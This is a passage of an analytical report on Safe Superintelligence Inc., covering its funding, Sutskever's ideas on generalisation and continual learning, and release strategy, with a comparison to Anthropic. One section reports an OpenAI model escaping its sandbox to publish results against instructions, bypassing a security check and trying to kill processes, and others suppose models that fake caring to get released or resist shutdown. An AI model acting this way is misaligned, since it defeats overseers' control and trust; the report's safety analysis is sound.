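It is not publicly known who controls SSI's board. The company has not published its directors, the number of votes Sutskever holds, or any terms it agreed with investors. Investors in private companies often negotiate board seats or a veto over a sale, and some of SSI's may have done so. Meta's failed bid is weak evidence of who has control, since Sutskever may have had the votes to refuse on his own, or the investors may have agreed with him because they expected a better price later.

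Sutskever voted to dismiss Altman as a member of OpenAI's board in November 2023, yet SSI has no known equivalent of that board. An ordinary structure protects the company from a similar dismissal, but it may leave nobody with both the duty and the power to overrule Sutskever if his judgement on safety is wrong.

### What investors bought and what they will want

Selling shares gives SSI some of the protection from commercial pressure that its founders promise, as its 2025 funding round shows.

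If the $32 billion valuation included the new money, investors who paid $2 billion bought 2/32 of SSI, or 6.25 per cent. SSI never has to repay that money or pay interest on it, so it can't go bankrupt by missing a payment to these investors. The existing owners' shares became a smaller part of the company, so a 20 per cent stake would have fallen to 18.75 per cent.

On the same assumption, the investors of September 2024 bought 20 per cent of SSI for $1 billion. The 2025 round diluted their stake to 18.75 per cent but raised its value on paper to $6 billion. SSI had sold nothing in the seven months between the rounds, so the gain came entirely from the higher value that the next group of investors placed on the company.

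The 2025 investors need something similar to happen to them. To triple their money, they would need their 6.25 per cent to be worth $6 billion. That would value SSI at $96 billion, or about $107 billion if later rounds reduce their holding by a tenth. The gain would still be only on paper until somebody paid them cash. SSI could pay them out of profits, but it would need a product first. A larger company could buy SSI, but Sutskever has already turned one down. They could also sell their shares at a higher valuation to a new investor, who would then have to find a way to profit from a higher starting price.

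Venture funds can wait for years, but they usually have to return money to their own backers within about a decade. SSI also has to keep them interested because, without revenue, it must raise more money whenever its cash runs low, and ten times the compute will presumably use up that cash much faster. Investors have the most influence when SSI needs their money, so its insulation lasts only as long as its cash. The company doesn't publish its cash balance or its spending.

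SSI has at least kept open the option of selling something. Its trademark applications cover both research and AI offered as an online service with "thinking skills beyond the level of human intelligence". In January 2026 the trademark office was still waiting for evidence that SSI was using the name in business. Lawyers routinely claim more uses for a trademark than a company plans, and a paid service would fit the straight shot as long as superintelligence was the first thing SSI sold.

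The only evidence that investors have become impatient is an unsourced estimate in Globes in August 2026 that some of them were pressing for progress towards a product. The newspaper mentioned Nvidia, Alphabet, Sequoia, Greenoaks, the Atreides fund, the investor Yuri Milner, and the Israeli investors OurCrowd and VentureIsrael. The list is not entirely convincing, because Nvidia had invested only a month earlier to pay for a year of expansion, and it profits from SSI's demand for chips whether or not SSI sells anything.

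The funds on the list have a clearer motive, since they profit only if their shares rise. Gavin Baker of Atreides raised public expectations of a product when he announced that a first model was imminent, but this doesn't prove that he privately pressured Sutskever.

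## What is Safe Superintelligence Inc. trying to build, and how would it be safe?

SSI's investors are backing a research idea that Sutskever has described in public only in outline. He gave the fullest account so far in *Ilya Sutskever*, a long interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel from November 2025. He argued that AI models learn badly compared with people, that SSI has ideas for fixing this, and that the fix might also make AI easier to align. He explained the problem in detail but would not explain the fix.

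### Why models learn worse than people

Sutskever began by asking why models did very well on hard tests, yet had far less effect on the economy than those results suggested and made strange mistakes. In his example, a programmer asks a model to fix a bug, and the model introduces a second one. When the programmer complains about the second bug, the model brings back the first.

Sutskever traced part of the problem to the way developers train models. In pre-training, a model learns to predict a huge amount of text. In reinforcement learning, it then attempts tasks, and its parameters, the internal numbers that determine its output, are adjusted based on how each attempt scores. Pre-training uses nearly all the text available, but developers have to choose the tasks for reinforcement learning. He suspects that, perhaps without meaning to, they choose tasks that resemble the tests they want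 a new model to do well on.

This would matter less if models generalised well, applying what they learned on one task to others. Sutskever compared two students of competitive programming, one who practises for 10,000 hours and one who practises for only 100 and also does very well. He and Patel agreed that the second would have the better career. Sutskever said that models are like the first student, but to an even greater degree.

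A 15-year-old has seen a tiny fraction of the data that a model trains on and knows far less, but understands what they know more deeply. One possible explanation is that evolution did the training in advance. Sutskever accepts this for vision and movement, which our ancestors needed for many millions of years, but they had no use for algebra or computer code. He argued that if people still learn these quickly and reliably, they probably have a better way of learning and not just a better starting point. The argument isn't conclusive, since evolution could have supplied general abilities, such as planning, that mathematicians now use.

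One possible ingredient is a value function, which estimates during a task how well things are going. Without one, a model may take thousands of steps before it gets a score, and it learns nothing until then. A chess player who loses a piece knows before the game ends that something went wrong. Sutskever suspects that emotions help do this in people. He recalled reading about a man who lost his emotions through brain damage and could still solve puzzles, but needed hours to choose his socks.

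But Sutskever thinks a value function only speeds up learning that is possible without it, so it can't be his whole answer. When Patel asked what the rest was, Sutskever said he had many opinions but that "not all machine learning ideas are discussed freely". His evidence that a solution exists is that people learn this way. He acknowledged that human learning might be harder to copy if our neurons do more computing than we think.

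Rising test scores can't settle whether Sutskever is right, because his claim is about how much training a model needs and how far its skills carry over. A model could outperform every programmer and still have needed a million times as much practice. A fairer test would give people and models the same few examples of an unfamiliar job. Models have improved a great deal since the interview, but the puzzle he started from remains. In December 2026 one reviewer, thezvi, judged in *AI #197* that GPT-6.2 Astra was intelligent but had become less useful in many ways. Sutskever expected existing methods to keep improving for some time before stalling, and he put a system that learns as well as a person 5 to 20 years away.

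### A superintelligent 15-year-old

Sutskever would rather build "a superintelligent 15-year-old" than a finished system that can do every job. He described an eager student who knows little and goes off to become a programmer or a doctor. Patel described this as a mind that can learn to do every job, and Sutskever agreed. People often picture AGI as the finished system, but Sutskever objected that a human would fail that standard, since people lack most knowledge and learn what they need as they go.

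When released, such a system would not yet be a superintelligence in this report's sense, but would become one later by learning in offices and hospitals. SSI's straight shot would therefore end with the release of a system that still has to learn, and Sutskever expects a period of trial and error after that. This is hard to reconcile with his wish for AI to be "safe like nuclear safety", because engineers don't use trial and error to find a reactor's safe operating temperature.

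Patel saw two ways the learner could quickly become very powerful. It could get better than people at AI research and improve itself, or many copies could learn different jobs and then merge what they learned, which human brains can't do. If 1,000 copies each spent six months in a different profession, the combined system would have 500 years of work experience.

Sutskever thought very rapid economic growth was possible but hard to predict. He doubted that identical copies would add much to research, where people who think differently are more useful. He also expected companies to specialise, so that one firm's AI would be best at litigation and another's at some other complicated business. Patel objected that the first company with such a learner could send a copy into every job. Sutskever called this a valid argument, but his strong intuition was that it wouldn't happen. He reasoned that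 acquiring expertise takes a lot of compute, so rivals wouldn't want to repeat each other's learning. That explains why latecomers would specialise, but not why the first company would stop at one field.

### When a model changes while it works

The 15-year-old depends on continual learning, in which a model keeps learning after its initial training by updating its parameters. Most models don't do this. When a user gives one a document, the model holds the text in a temporary store called the context window, and its parameters don't change. In a related technique, test-time training, the model adjusts its parameters using the material it is working on, such as that document. The developer can discard the adjustments after the task, but if they are kept, the technique is a form of continual learning.

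A hypothetical model with a single parameter, *w*, shows what can go wrong. A chemical supplier uses it to decide which orders to approve. The model multiplies the number of litres by *w* to get a risk score and refuses any order that scores above 10. At release *w* is 2, so the model refuses anything over 5 litres. Safety testers try orders of 6, 8 and 20 litres. The model refuses all three, and the testers approve it for use.

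In its first week the model gives a school's order for 4 litres a score of 8. An employee tells it that the right score was 4, and it applies its learning rule:

new *w* = old *w* − 0.05 × (its score − correct score) × litres

The new value is 2 − 0.05 × 4 × 4 = 1.2. The school's order now scores 4.8, close to what the employee wanted. But an order for 8 litres scores 9.6, so the model now approves an order it refused in testing. Nobody attacked the model or taught it anything about large orders, and the employee's correction was reasonable.

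Such side effects are much harder to see in a real model with billions of parameters. *Ilya新模型要来了？* (2026), from the Chinese AI outlet 机器之心, describes the best-known one, catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses an ability it already had when it learns a new task. The lost ability could be refusing dangerous requests. Uri Eliabayev, an AI consultant, told Globes that constant learning might change the nature of SSI's model in unexpected ways and that there was no proof it would be more secure.

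A test before release is weaker evidence about a model that keeps learning after release, because the tested system is no longer the one in use. A fixed model can also behave differently when its context changes, but its developer can restore the tested model by clearing the context. If a thousand copies learn in a thousand workplaces, they become a thousand different models, and merging them creates another untested model.

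The developer could test again after every correction. In the example, repeating the three orders would expose the fault at once. Retesting works less well when the testers don't know which cases matter, and it takes more work as the number of copies and updates grows.

Another option is to limit the updates. If *w* could move no more than 0.2 from its tested value, the cut-off would always lie between about 4.5 and 5.6 litres, and the testers could rule out the 8-litre order in advance. But the school's order would still score 7.2, nearly twice what the employee wanted. According to 机器之心, large models present the same dilemma, because a model can't learn effectively if the updates are too cautious, but its abilities, behaviour and safety boundaries may shift unpredictably if they are too aggressive. Developers of large models also have no simple way to calculate an update's worst effect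 from its size.

With monitoring, a person or a second, fixed model reviews the decisions the model makes in its actual work, and the developer restores the last tested version if something goes wrong. That should be enough for chemical orders, but it may not be for a system that understands its work much better than the monitor does, or one whose first serious mistake is irreversible.

A careful developer would presumably combine all three, as a hospital supervises a junior doctor and allows more independence as the doctor's record improves. SSI has not published a plan for doing this.

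### Caring about sentient life

Sutskever connected SSI's technical research to alignment through generalisation. An AI system has to learn human values and then act on them in situations its training did not cover. He called both abilities fragile and suggested that both weaknesses are examples of unreliable generalisation. If a model trained not to lie to customers later lied to its developers about a test, then on Sutskever's view it would have failed to generalise honesty. A model that generalised better might not lie in that situation.

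One set of examples can fit several goals. If developers punish only the lies they catch, their examples fit "don't lie" and "don't get caught lying" equally well. A better learner could learn the second goal and pursue it more skilfully. Sutskever called questions about the effects of much better generalisation "still unanswerable".

Better learning also leaves open what the system should care about. At OpenAI's 2022 holiday party, Sutskever said the goal was a "mankind-loving AGI", according to JNS. In the 2025 interview, he preferred an AI that cares about all sentient life. He thinks this might be easier to build than an AI that cares only about people, because the AI will itself be sentient. He argued that people model others with the same brain circuits they use to model themselves, because that is efficient, and that this produces empathy, even for animals. An AI that understood other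 beings in the same way might care about them too.

Patel objected that most sentient beings would eventually be AIs, perhaps trillions or quadrillions. If there were 8 billion people and 8 trillion sentient AIs, people would be about 0.1 per cent of the beings the system cared about. If it weighed them all equally, it might well give land and electricity to data centres at people's expense. Sutskever conceded that his criterion might not be the best one. He wanted it on a short list of ideas that companies could use when they needed them.

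Somebody would also have to decide which beings are sentient, and there is no accepted test. If the AI isn't sentient, Sutskever's argument for why it would care about others loses its main premise. If it is, shutting it down or retraining it might count as harming sentient life, and it could resist because its developers had taught it to care about sentient life.

AI developers and researchers disagree widely about the moral status of AI. thezvi describes a paper from the non-profit Center for AI Safety that calls for the "neutralization" of AIs to remove any grounds for claiming they deserve rights. He thinks this would damage alignment and make the relationship between people and AI hostile. If the proposal covers sentience, it would remove the property that Sutskever's argument relies on.

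Understanding other minds doesn't guarantee kindness either. Good con artists understand the people they cheat, and many people who feel empathy for animals still eat them. Sutskever acknowledged that human empathy for animals might not be strong enough.

Even if an AI did care about people, its developers would struggle to verify that. For example, testers might ask two systems how to treat a patient with very expensive medical needs. One system wants to help the patient and the other has learned that kind answers get it released, but both give the same answer. To tell them apart, the developers would have to find the motives inside each model or make the second system believe nobody was watching, and a superintelligence would be hard to fool. With continual learning, they would also have to repeat the check, because an AI that cared when they tested it could stop caring as it learned.

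Sutskever also said that a sufficiently powerful system might produce results we don't like if it pursued even a sensible goal single-mindedly. He suggested that the answer might be not to build an ordinary reinforcement learning agent. His examples were people, who tire of one reward and turn to another, and governments, whose branches are in a permanent fight. He did not develop this idea into a design.

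### Limiting the strongest systems

Sutskever also proposes capping the power of the strongest superintelligence. A capped system that had learned the wrong values could do less damage, and people or other AI systems might still be able to stop it. He expects several developers to build such systems at roughly the same time, and he worries about a computing cluster the size of a continent. He said "I'm not sure" about how to impose a cap, though he mentioned some kind of agreement.

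Whoever enforced the agreement would need something to measure. Compute is a natural choice because large data centres are hard to hide, but SSI hopes to make its models learn more efficiently. Suppose the agreement allowed 100,000 chips per system and SSI found a method ten times as efficient as everyone else's. Its system could match a rival's million-chip system and still be within the limit.

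In November 2026, Altman and Brockman called for shared limits on superintelligence and suggested a different measure, perplexity. Constantin describes it as a score of how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between ten equally likely words, so a lower score is better. Such a limit might not stop a superintelligent 15-year-old, which could be poor at predicting text on its first day because it knew so little, and later overtake the models that the limit had stopped. Regulators would have to keep measuring it while it worked, and treat copies that pool their knowledge as one system.

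Constantin points out that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen after a breach. These gaps matter because a company that is the only one to obey a limit may fall behind. OpenAI says its September pause in training and testing came "at a real competitive cost".

Sutskever thinks things could go well for quite some time if the first several powerful AI systems care about people, but he still doubts, as he did in 2023, that any arrangement will last. Giving everyone a personal AI might not help, because the AI would earn the money and handle the politics while its owner read a short report and told it to carry on. His long-term solution, which he said he didn't like, is for people to become part AI through an advanced brain implant, so that they understand whatever their AI understands.

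### The model that was due in August

Rumours in August 2026 suggested that outsiders would soon have a model by which to judge these ideas. Gavin Baker said on a podcast early that month that SSI planned to release its first model in August, according to 机器之心. As an investor, he could well have known the company's plans, though he also stood to gain from public excitement. Globes' *השקעה מאנבידיה ומועד השקה*, the Hebrew version of the newspaper's 26 August report, gives his date as the end of the month, so the launch seemed only days away.

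机器之心 also collected two posts from 25 August. Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, wrote that he had just got access to a new model and that it would be the most important release of the year. He gave no test results and named neither the model nor its developer. Readers linked the post to SSI because his firm is one of its investors, but the firm also invests in other AI companies. Andrew Curran, who comments on AI news, then wrote that a lab outside the leading group had made a breakthrough in continual learning. He said this was based on unverified rumours.

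Globes quotes a post in which a senior AI researcher at the University of Toronto, where Sutskever took his doctorate, claimed that an unnamed, low-profile company had given him access to a model with unlimited context. (The English edition has "unlimited contact", apparently a mistranslation.) He said the model knew everything he had written in 15 years. Even if the post was accurate and the company was SSI, it would not show that the model used continual learning. A model with fixed parameters could do the same with a very large context window or by searching an archive of his writing.

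Globes reported that SSI had apparently found a way to update a model's parameters while it reads a document. Unnamed experts told the newspaper that this should also make the model safer, because SSI was thought to have stopped such updates from weakening a model's safety restraints. The newspaper gave no evidence for either claim. 机器之心 noted that nobody had verified the breakthrough, and that people suspected continual learning largely because Sutskever had talked about it in 2025. The rumours may therefore add little to what was already in the interview.

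No release had been reported by early December 2026. Baker may have described a real plan that the company later changed, or he may have been wrong.

### How much of a safety method is public?

Patel asked Sutskever more than once what SSI would do differently to make superintelligence go well. Sutskever replied that he had promising ideas about generalisation to investigate, and later that SSI's main distinction was its technical approach. He expects that all the leading companies will eventually want the first superintelligence to care for sentient life, care for people, be democratic, or combine these, so by his account SSI's aim won't set it apart for long. In July 2026 he gave only slightly more detail about the research, saying it concerned "overlooked aspects of how the human brain functions", The Decoder reported.

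SSI has publicly stated its aim and its hypothesis that models which generalise better will be easier to align, but it has disclosed almost nothing about its method. Outsiders don't know how it would train a model to care, how it would check that the training had worked, or how far it would let a model change after release.

They also don't know what result would persuade Sutskever that he was wrong. He told Patel that a strong belief about how AI has to work sustains him when experiments contradict it, since the experiment may just have a bug. That habit is useful for a researcher with an unfashionable idea, but it would be dangerous if it led someone to dismiss a failed safety test as a bug.

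SSI may find it unusually hard to publish its safety methods while keeping its best ideas about capabilities secret, as most companies could. If Sutskever's hypothesis is correct, the method that makes SSI's models learn well is also a large part of what makes them safe, so the company could not explain their safety without revealing that method.

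## Is it safer to release late or to release in steps?

SSI's secrecy about its methods would matter less if people outside the company could use its models and see how they behave. But its founders chose to release nothing until the superintelligence is ready, which they present as safer. OpenAI argues that a developer makes AI safe by releasing it in steps and learning from each release. Sutskever has moved somewhat towards OpenAI's view since 2024.

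### The case for waiting

Suppose a lab is about to launch a model when its safety team asks for three more weeks to investigate an odd test result. Then a competitor launches something similar and customers start to switch. The managers now have to weigh the three-week delay against losing more customers, although the test result is as worrying as before. A lab with nothing to sell doesn't face that decision. Sutskever told Patel that companies in the market have to make difficult trade-offs, and that it is nice to "come out only when we are ready, and not before".

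Releasing late removes the deadlines that rivals' launches create. But SSI would probably still hurry if it believed somebody else was about to build a superintelligence, and it has to show results before its money runs out.

A launch also gives competitors information. Sutskever doubts that releasing a new kind of AI would show them how it works, but he thinks it would show them that "something different is possible". That could help a company that has twenty research ideas and can't tell which are good. Competitors might then reproduce the capabilities first and the safety later, or never. They may not need to understand the method, because they can train a cheaper model on the answers of an expensive one, a practice called distillation. thezvi describes the best open models, which anyone can download, as largely the result of fraudulent distillation.

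Finally, people come to depend on a product. If a hospital has built its appointment system on a model, the developer can't switch the model off the day it finds a flaw without disrupting appointments. A developer that has released nothing can shelve a model without disrupting any customers. Companies with customers can also do this before a model launches. According to thezvi, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra this way and released a cheaper model, GPT-6.1 Sol, a day later.

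### The case for steps

OpenAI's view used to be closer to SSI's. OpenAI writes in *How we think about safety and alignment* that it once expected AGI to arrive in a single jump from toy problems to world-changing systems. If that were true, developers could only practise for that jump by treating today's systems with more caution than their abilities seem to justify. OpenAI did this with GPT-2, an early text generator, which it at first withheld for fear of malicious use.

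The company now expects a series of steadily more useful systems, with the first AGI as one of them. Developers can learn from each system how to make the next one safe, so that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". Users try things that no tester thought of, and the developer corrects what goes wrong while the model is still fairly weak.

Releasing in steps also gives institutions time to adjust. A school that has dealt with a chatbot that writes mediocre essays can change its exams before a better chatbot arrives. OpenAI counts social disruption as a type of failure separate from misuse and misalignment, and even a perfectly aligned superintelligence could cause a lot of disruption if nobody had seen anything like it before.

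Patel made a similar argument to Sutskever, saying he couldn't think of another branch of engineering in which people had made something safe mostly by thinking about how to do it. Planes crash less often per mile than they did decades ago, and bugs in the Linux operating system are harder to find, because people used these things, noticed the failures and fixed them.

Computer chips are a partial exception, because nobody can rewire a chip after selling it. thezvi remarks that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, is used to products that have to work every time. But Nvidia also learns from each generation of chips before it designs the next. The better objection is that a superintelligence might fail on a scale that leaves nobody able to investigate, whereas a plane crash kills the people on board and investigators can still study the wreck.

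OpenAI's critics have mostly complained about where it places the burden of proof. Fortune (2025) reported that Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, accused the company of rewriting its own history in the post. He thought the post subtly favoured releasing a model unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has long warned about superintelligence, makes a related complaint in *A response to OpenAI’s “How we think about safety and alignment”*. It argues that OpenAI's plan for preventing a superintelligence from killing everyone rests on unproven assumptions, and that OpenAI should take responsibility for proving them.

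The case for releasing in steps depends most on the assumption that weak models fail in the same ways as strong ones. If they do, releasing in steps is clearly useful, but if a dangerous tendency appears only above some level of ability, a developer can release ten weaker models without learning anything about it. OpenAI partly concedes this, describing lessons from earlier models as "useful but not definitive" for later ones.

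OpenAI has also not promised to release everything. In 2023 it wrote that it would significantly change its plans for continuous deployment if the harms, such as a faster and less safe race, began to outweigh the benefits. In the later post, it says it might restrict a very risky model to trusted users, or keep the model internal and release only the tools and technologies the model develops, which is close to a straight shot.

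### How Sutskever's view changed

SSI launched in June 2024 with a plan to release nothing before superintelligence. JNS still described this as the company's stated position in early 2025, although Sutskever had already hedged a little when Reuters asked him about it. Sutskever answered "Maybe" when Patel asked in November 2025 whether SSI still planned a straight shot to superintelligence.

He gave two reasons the plan might change. The first, a practical one, was that superintelligence might take a long time. He forecast 5 to 20 years for a system that learns as well as a person, so this reason could already apply, since few investors will want to wait 20 years for a first product. The second was that he thinks it is valuable for the strongest AI to be in use and affecting people's lives.

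He mainly meant that people need to see powerful AI to believe in it. He compared the problem to talking about old age with people who aren't old. They can try to imagine being frail, but then they go back to a life in which they aren't. Similarly, an essay about what AI will do is merely interesting, but watching an AI do it is "incomparable". He thinks most people who work on AI can't imagine its future power either.

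Sutskever expects this exposure to change behaviour. He predicted that once AI starts to feel powerful, AI companies will become much more paranoid about safety, fierce competitors will begin to work together on it, and governments and the public will want to act. Events in 2026 fit the prediction reasonably well. OpenAI now wants shared safety standards for the whole industry, and the White House has cleared the leading labs to meet and agree on some, according to thezvi. SSI believes in showing people powerful AI, but its competitors' models prompted these changes, and SSI has so far contributed nothing visible to them.

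He said he had come to place more importance on AI being deployed "incrementally and in advance", and that this might affect SSI's plans. He added that even a straight shot would end in a gradual release, and that the plans differ in what is released first. This narrows the disagreement with OpenAI considerably. Both companies would start with a small group of users and expand, but OpenAI would start with a model much weaker than a superintelligence.

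The straight shot is still the official plan at Safe Superintelligence (SSI). NVIDIA's July 2026 announcement with SSI describes it as a "straight-shot" lab with one product. But that description is in the standard company paragraph at the end of the press release and copies wording that has been on SSI's website since the company launched, so it may not reflect a fresh decision. In August, Globes described an SSI language model as days away. Releasing it would have departed from the plan, but nobody has reported a release. SSI has probably kept its stated plan while its chief executive has become willing to drop it.

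### Is an unreleased model a contained one?

The argument for waiting assumes that a model can do little harm outside the company before its release. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) presents evidence against this, from an internal model that OpenAI had designed to work alone for very long periods. About two months earlier, the company had announced that this model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known claim in geometry.

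During an internal test, the model found a significant improvement in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public challenge to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to post its results only on Slack, the company's internal chat service, but the challenge's instructions were to post them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model followed the challenge's instructions. Its sandbox, a closed computing environment, was supposed to block outside access, but the model spent an hour finding a weakness that let it through. Earlier models had given up when the sandbox blocked them.

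OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen it. Six successive record-breaking entries cited it. Opus 4.7, a model made by OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, produced one of the six while the company Prime Intellect was testing it on the same challenge.

An unreleased model had published its developer's research against instructions, and a competitor's model was soon building on it. Nobody was hurt, and the speedrun got faster, but a similar incident at SSI could end the secrecy that the straight shot is meant to protect, even if SSI had launched nothing.

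In another case, the model detected that other systems had solved its problem and tried to get their private solutions. When a security check blocked it, it bypassed the check and openly reported that it was doing so. OpenAI concluded that each action in a long task can look acceptable while the full sequence leads to an outcome nobody would approve.

OpenAI paused access to the model and turned the failures into new tests. It trained the model to remember its instructions better over long tasks, and it added a monitor that reviews the whole course of the work and can interrupt it. The company then replayed a small set of the earlier situations. The new safeguards caught considerably more misbehaviour, and the company judged everything they missed to be low severity. An outside assessor might have given a higher rating to one of the misses, an attempt to kill every process that the model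 had permission to stop on a machine, which failed only because the command timed out.

OpenAI says the experience reinforced the value of iterative deployment. The experience supports the claim that tests before deployment miss things, but OpenAI found the failures through testing and limited internal use, without any public release, and SSI could do the same. The episode also casts doubt on the idea that each model prepares developers for the next. Earlier models stopped at the edge of the sandbox, so using them gave little warning that this one would keep looking for a way out.

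### What happens inside the company

Internal deployment means using a model inside the company that developed it, before or without releasing it to the public. Every AI developer does some of this, but a straight shot depends on it completely. Sutskever's "superintelligent 15-year-old" is supposed to learn by working, and it can work only inside SSI until it is released. Its tasks would presumably include AI research, which would give it access to the code and training runs for its own successor. A model with a subtle fault could pass it on to that successor before anyone outside had used either one.

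Outsiders can see very little of this. OpenAI's July post doesn't give the number of incidents or the length of the pause, and outsiders learned how the speedrun entry had escaped because OpenAI chose to explain it. Developers also see little of what other developers do. In *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI complains that it makes serious safety decisions, including a pause in September 2026, without knowing whether other labs follow comparable standards. It adds that models have become harder to monitor as they have become more capable, so it wants developers to show that they can still monitor their models before passing a first capability threshold.

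Secrecy can also hide how far ahead a developer is. Suppose, for illustration, that a lab's own model doubles the speed of its research, and that six months later a better version quadruples it. The lab makes 12 months of ordinary progress in the first half of the year and 24 in the second. Outsiders would see this progress in two steps if the lab released a model every six months, but they would see all three years of it at once if the lab released nothing until the end of the year. The real speed-up might be much smaller, because experiments still need chips and time. But without releases, a government watching from outside couldn't tell whether the lab had tripled its pace or was stuck.

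One advantage of a hidden lead is that competitors who don't know about it have no reason to cut their own safety work to catch up. But nobody prepares for the system either, so the benefit depends heavily on the leader being careful and the system being sound. Secrecy also conflicts with Sutskever's point about showing people the AI, since regulators are unlikely to act on a system they don't know exists.

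### One flaw under three release plans

To compare the two plans, suppose that a model sometimes loses track of a user's early instruction, such as "don't contact the suppliers", when a task runs for several days and the user changes the goal halfway through. This happens in one out of 2,000 long tasks. Testers never trigger the flaw because, unlike real users, they write down the whole task at the start. Somebody notices the flaw in only one out of ten cases where it occurs.

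The table assumes that each person gives the model two long tasks a week. About 50 people work at SSI, and the other numbers are made up.

| Who uses the model | Long tasks per week | Failures per week | Average wait until somebody notices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 employees | 100 | 0.05 | 200 weeks |
| 1,000 trusted users | 2,000 | 1 | 10 weeks |
| 100,000 members of the public | 200,000 | 100 | 17 hours |

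The average number of failures before somebody notices one is the same in every row. If people notice one failure in ten, the average is ten, whether those failures take four years or less than a day. But if the developer then needs a week to withdraw the model, the public release produces another 100 failures and the trusted group only one. For a flaw of this sort, the trusted group looks like the best choice because it avoids most of the damage, though the ten-week delay might lose a general AI developer some customers.

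For the lab that stays internal, launching without having noticed the flaw is a worse problem than a long wait. If it launched after a year of use by its own staff, the chance that anybody had noticed the flaw would be only about 23 per cent. Most of the time, the flaw would reach the public in a far more capable model.

Better monitoring helps under every plan. If a monitor like OpenAI's raised the share of failures noticed from one in ten to one in two, it would cut the employees' wait from 200 weeks to 40 and the average number of failures before detection from ten to two. If SSI could afford the compute, it could also run 200,000 simulated tasks a week with other AI systems playing the users. This would work only if the simulated users changed their minds the way real ones do, and OpenAI warns that test conditions never perfectly match actual use.

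SSI could adopt the trusted-user plan without giving up much of its independence. A thousand users under confidentiality agreements would not create a mass market or a race to launch, though they would make leaks more likely. Sutskever's gradual release might look much like this. But under a straight shot, the first thousand users would be trying a system that is already superintelligent, or about to become so, and the ten failures before anyone noticed would come from that system.

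If a model of today's strength ignored ten instructions, the result might be ten annoyed suppliers, but even one ignored instruction might be unacceptable from a system that can run a company or design a virus. In that case neither plan is good enough, because under both the developer learns about a flaw only after something goes wrong. The developer would need to find the flaw by examining the model itself, and neither OpenAI nor SSI has shown that it can do that for a superintelligence. Releasing in steps gives a developer more chances to find a flaw while it does little harm, provided that the weaker models have the flaw at all.

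## What happened when a safety-first lab sold products?

Anthropic has taken the opposite approach to SSI's for five years. It sells its Claude models, releases new ones every few months, and argues that this makes AI safer. Like Sutskever, its seven founders decided that they needed a new company. They left OpenAI around the end of 2020 because they doubted that it would develop AI safely, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* reports that Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, had written most of OpenAI's charter.

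### The argument for selling

The founding argument has three parts. Safety researchers need frontier models, because the failures that matter most may not appear in weaker ones. Frontier models cost billions of dollars, so the lab needs revenue. A careful lab that leads the field can also raise standards across the industry, since competitors copy what works and governments can cite the lab as proof that a company can be careful and still compete.

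All of this assumes that other companies will build powerful AI whether or not Anthropic does. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that when many actors can build such systems, how they build them matters enormously, and that developers can change the size of the risk. The assumption is plausible, but Anthropic's participation also affects how other companies behave. If OpenAI and Google move faster because of its models, Anthropic will have helped create some of the danger it wants to reduce.

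Anthropic has since presented the argument to investors as a commercial strength. In a draft of its prospectus, the document a company must publish before selling shares to the public, it described frontier capability and safety as "mutually reinforcing", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. It also predicted that the market would reward safe and reliable systems, Dagens PS's *Anthropics prospekt innehåller både risker och krav på nya modeller* reports. That is easier to believe about a chatbot that invents fewer facts than about a six-month delay to investigate a fault that no customer has noticed. The founders designed Anthropic's governance partly for cases like that delay.

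### Who can overrule the founders?

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation whose stated purpose is to develop advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Its directors don't have to put that purpose ahead of profit, and they decide how to balance the two.

The founders therefore added the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is meant to have five trustees with no financial stake in the company. In December 2023 the trust elected one of the company's five directors, and Anthropic planned to raise that to three, according to TheWrap's *After OpenAI’s Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*. The trust can now elect and remove a majority of the board, but it can't dismiss the chief executive, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains. To remove Amodei against his will, the trustees would have to replace their directors until most of the board opposed him, and the board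 would then have to vote.

When OpenAI's board fired Altman in 2023, Anthropic's investors and clients asked whether the same thing could happen there. Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, told them it couldn't. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who had spoken with Anthropic while it was designing the trust, told TheWrap she thought it could.

Anthropic then changed the balance of power when it listed on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. It divided its shares into five classes.

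| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Share in profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, among others | One per share | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Google and Amazon | None on general matters | Yes |
| T | The trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors | No |
| F | The seven founders, through a joint company | 50.1% on general matters, including the election of the other directors | No |
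| E | Employees other than the founders | Special matters only | No |

Class F is a single share. Each founder gets one vote on how to use it, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, so four founders can win any general shareholder vote even if every other investor opposes them.

In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the prospectus, Zvi concludes that the founders and employees together can also overrule the trust. The employees' votes depend almost entirely on how many shares they have pledged to charity. OpenAI's staff reversed their board's decision in 2023 by threatening to leave, and Anthropic has in effect given its staff a formal version of that power. This would protect the company from reckless trustees, but it would also protect the founders if they were wrong about a danger and the trustees were right, which is when the trust seems most needed.

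Zvi adds that the trust looks like a body for good governance rather than AI safety. Its chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, comes from global health. The board's safety and risk committee consists of the head of the drug company Novartis and a former White House official, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. Both presumably know a lot about regulated risk, but neither is an AI researcher. Anthropic is also using an exemption from Nasdaq's rules to put Daniela Amodei, its president and Dario's sister, on the nominations and governance committee.

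Investors don't seem to have minded Anthropic's corporate structure. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) had suggested that some might pay less for a public benefit corporation, and Anthropic warned them that its structure could lead to decisions against their financial interests. The company still sold its shares for $83 each, above its target of $70 to $78, at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. Investors may have approved of the mission, or doubted that the founders would ever use their power at shareholders' expense.

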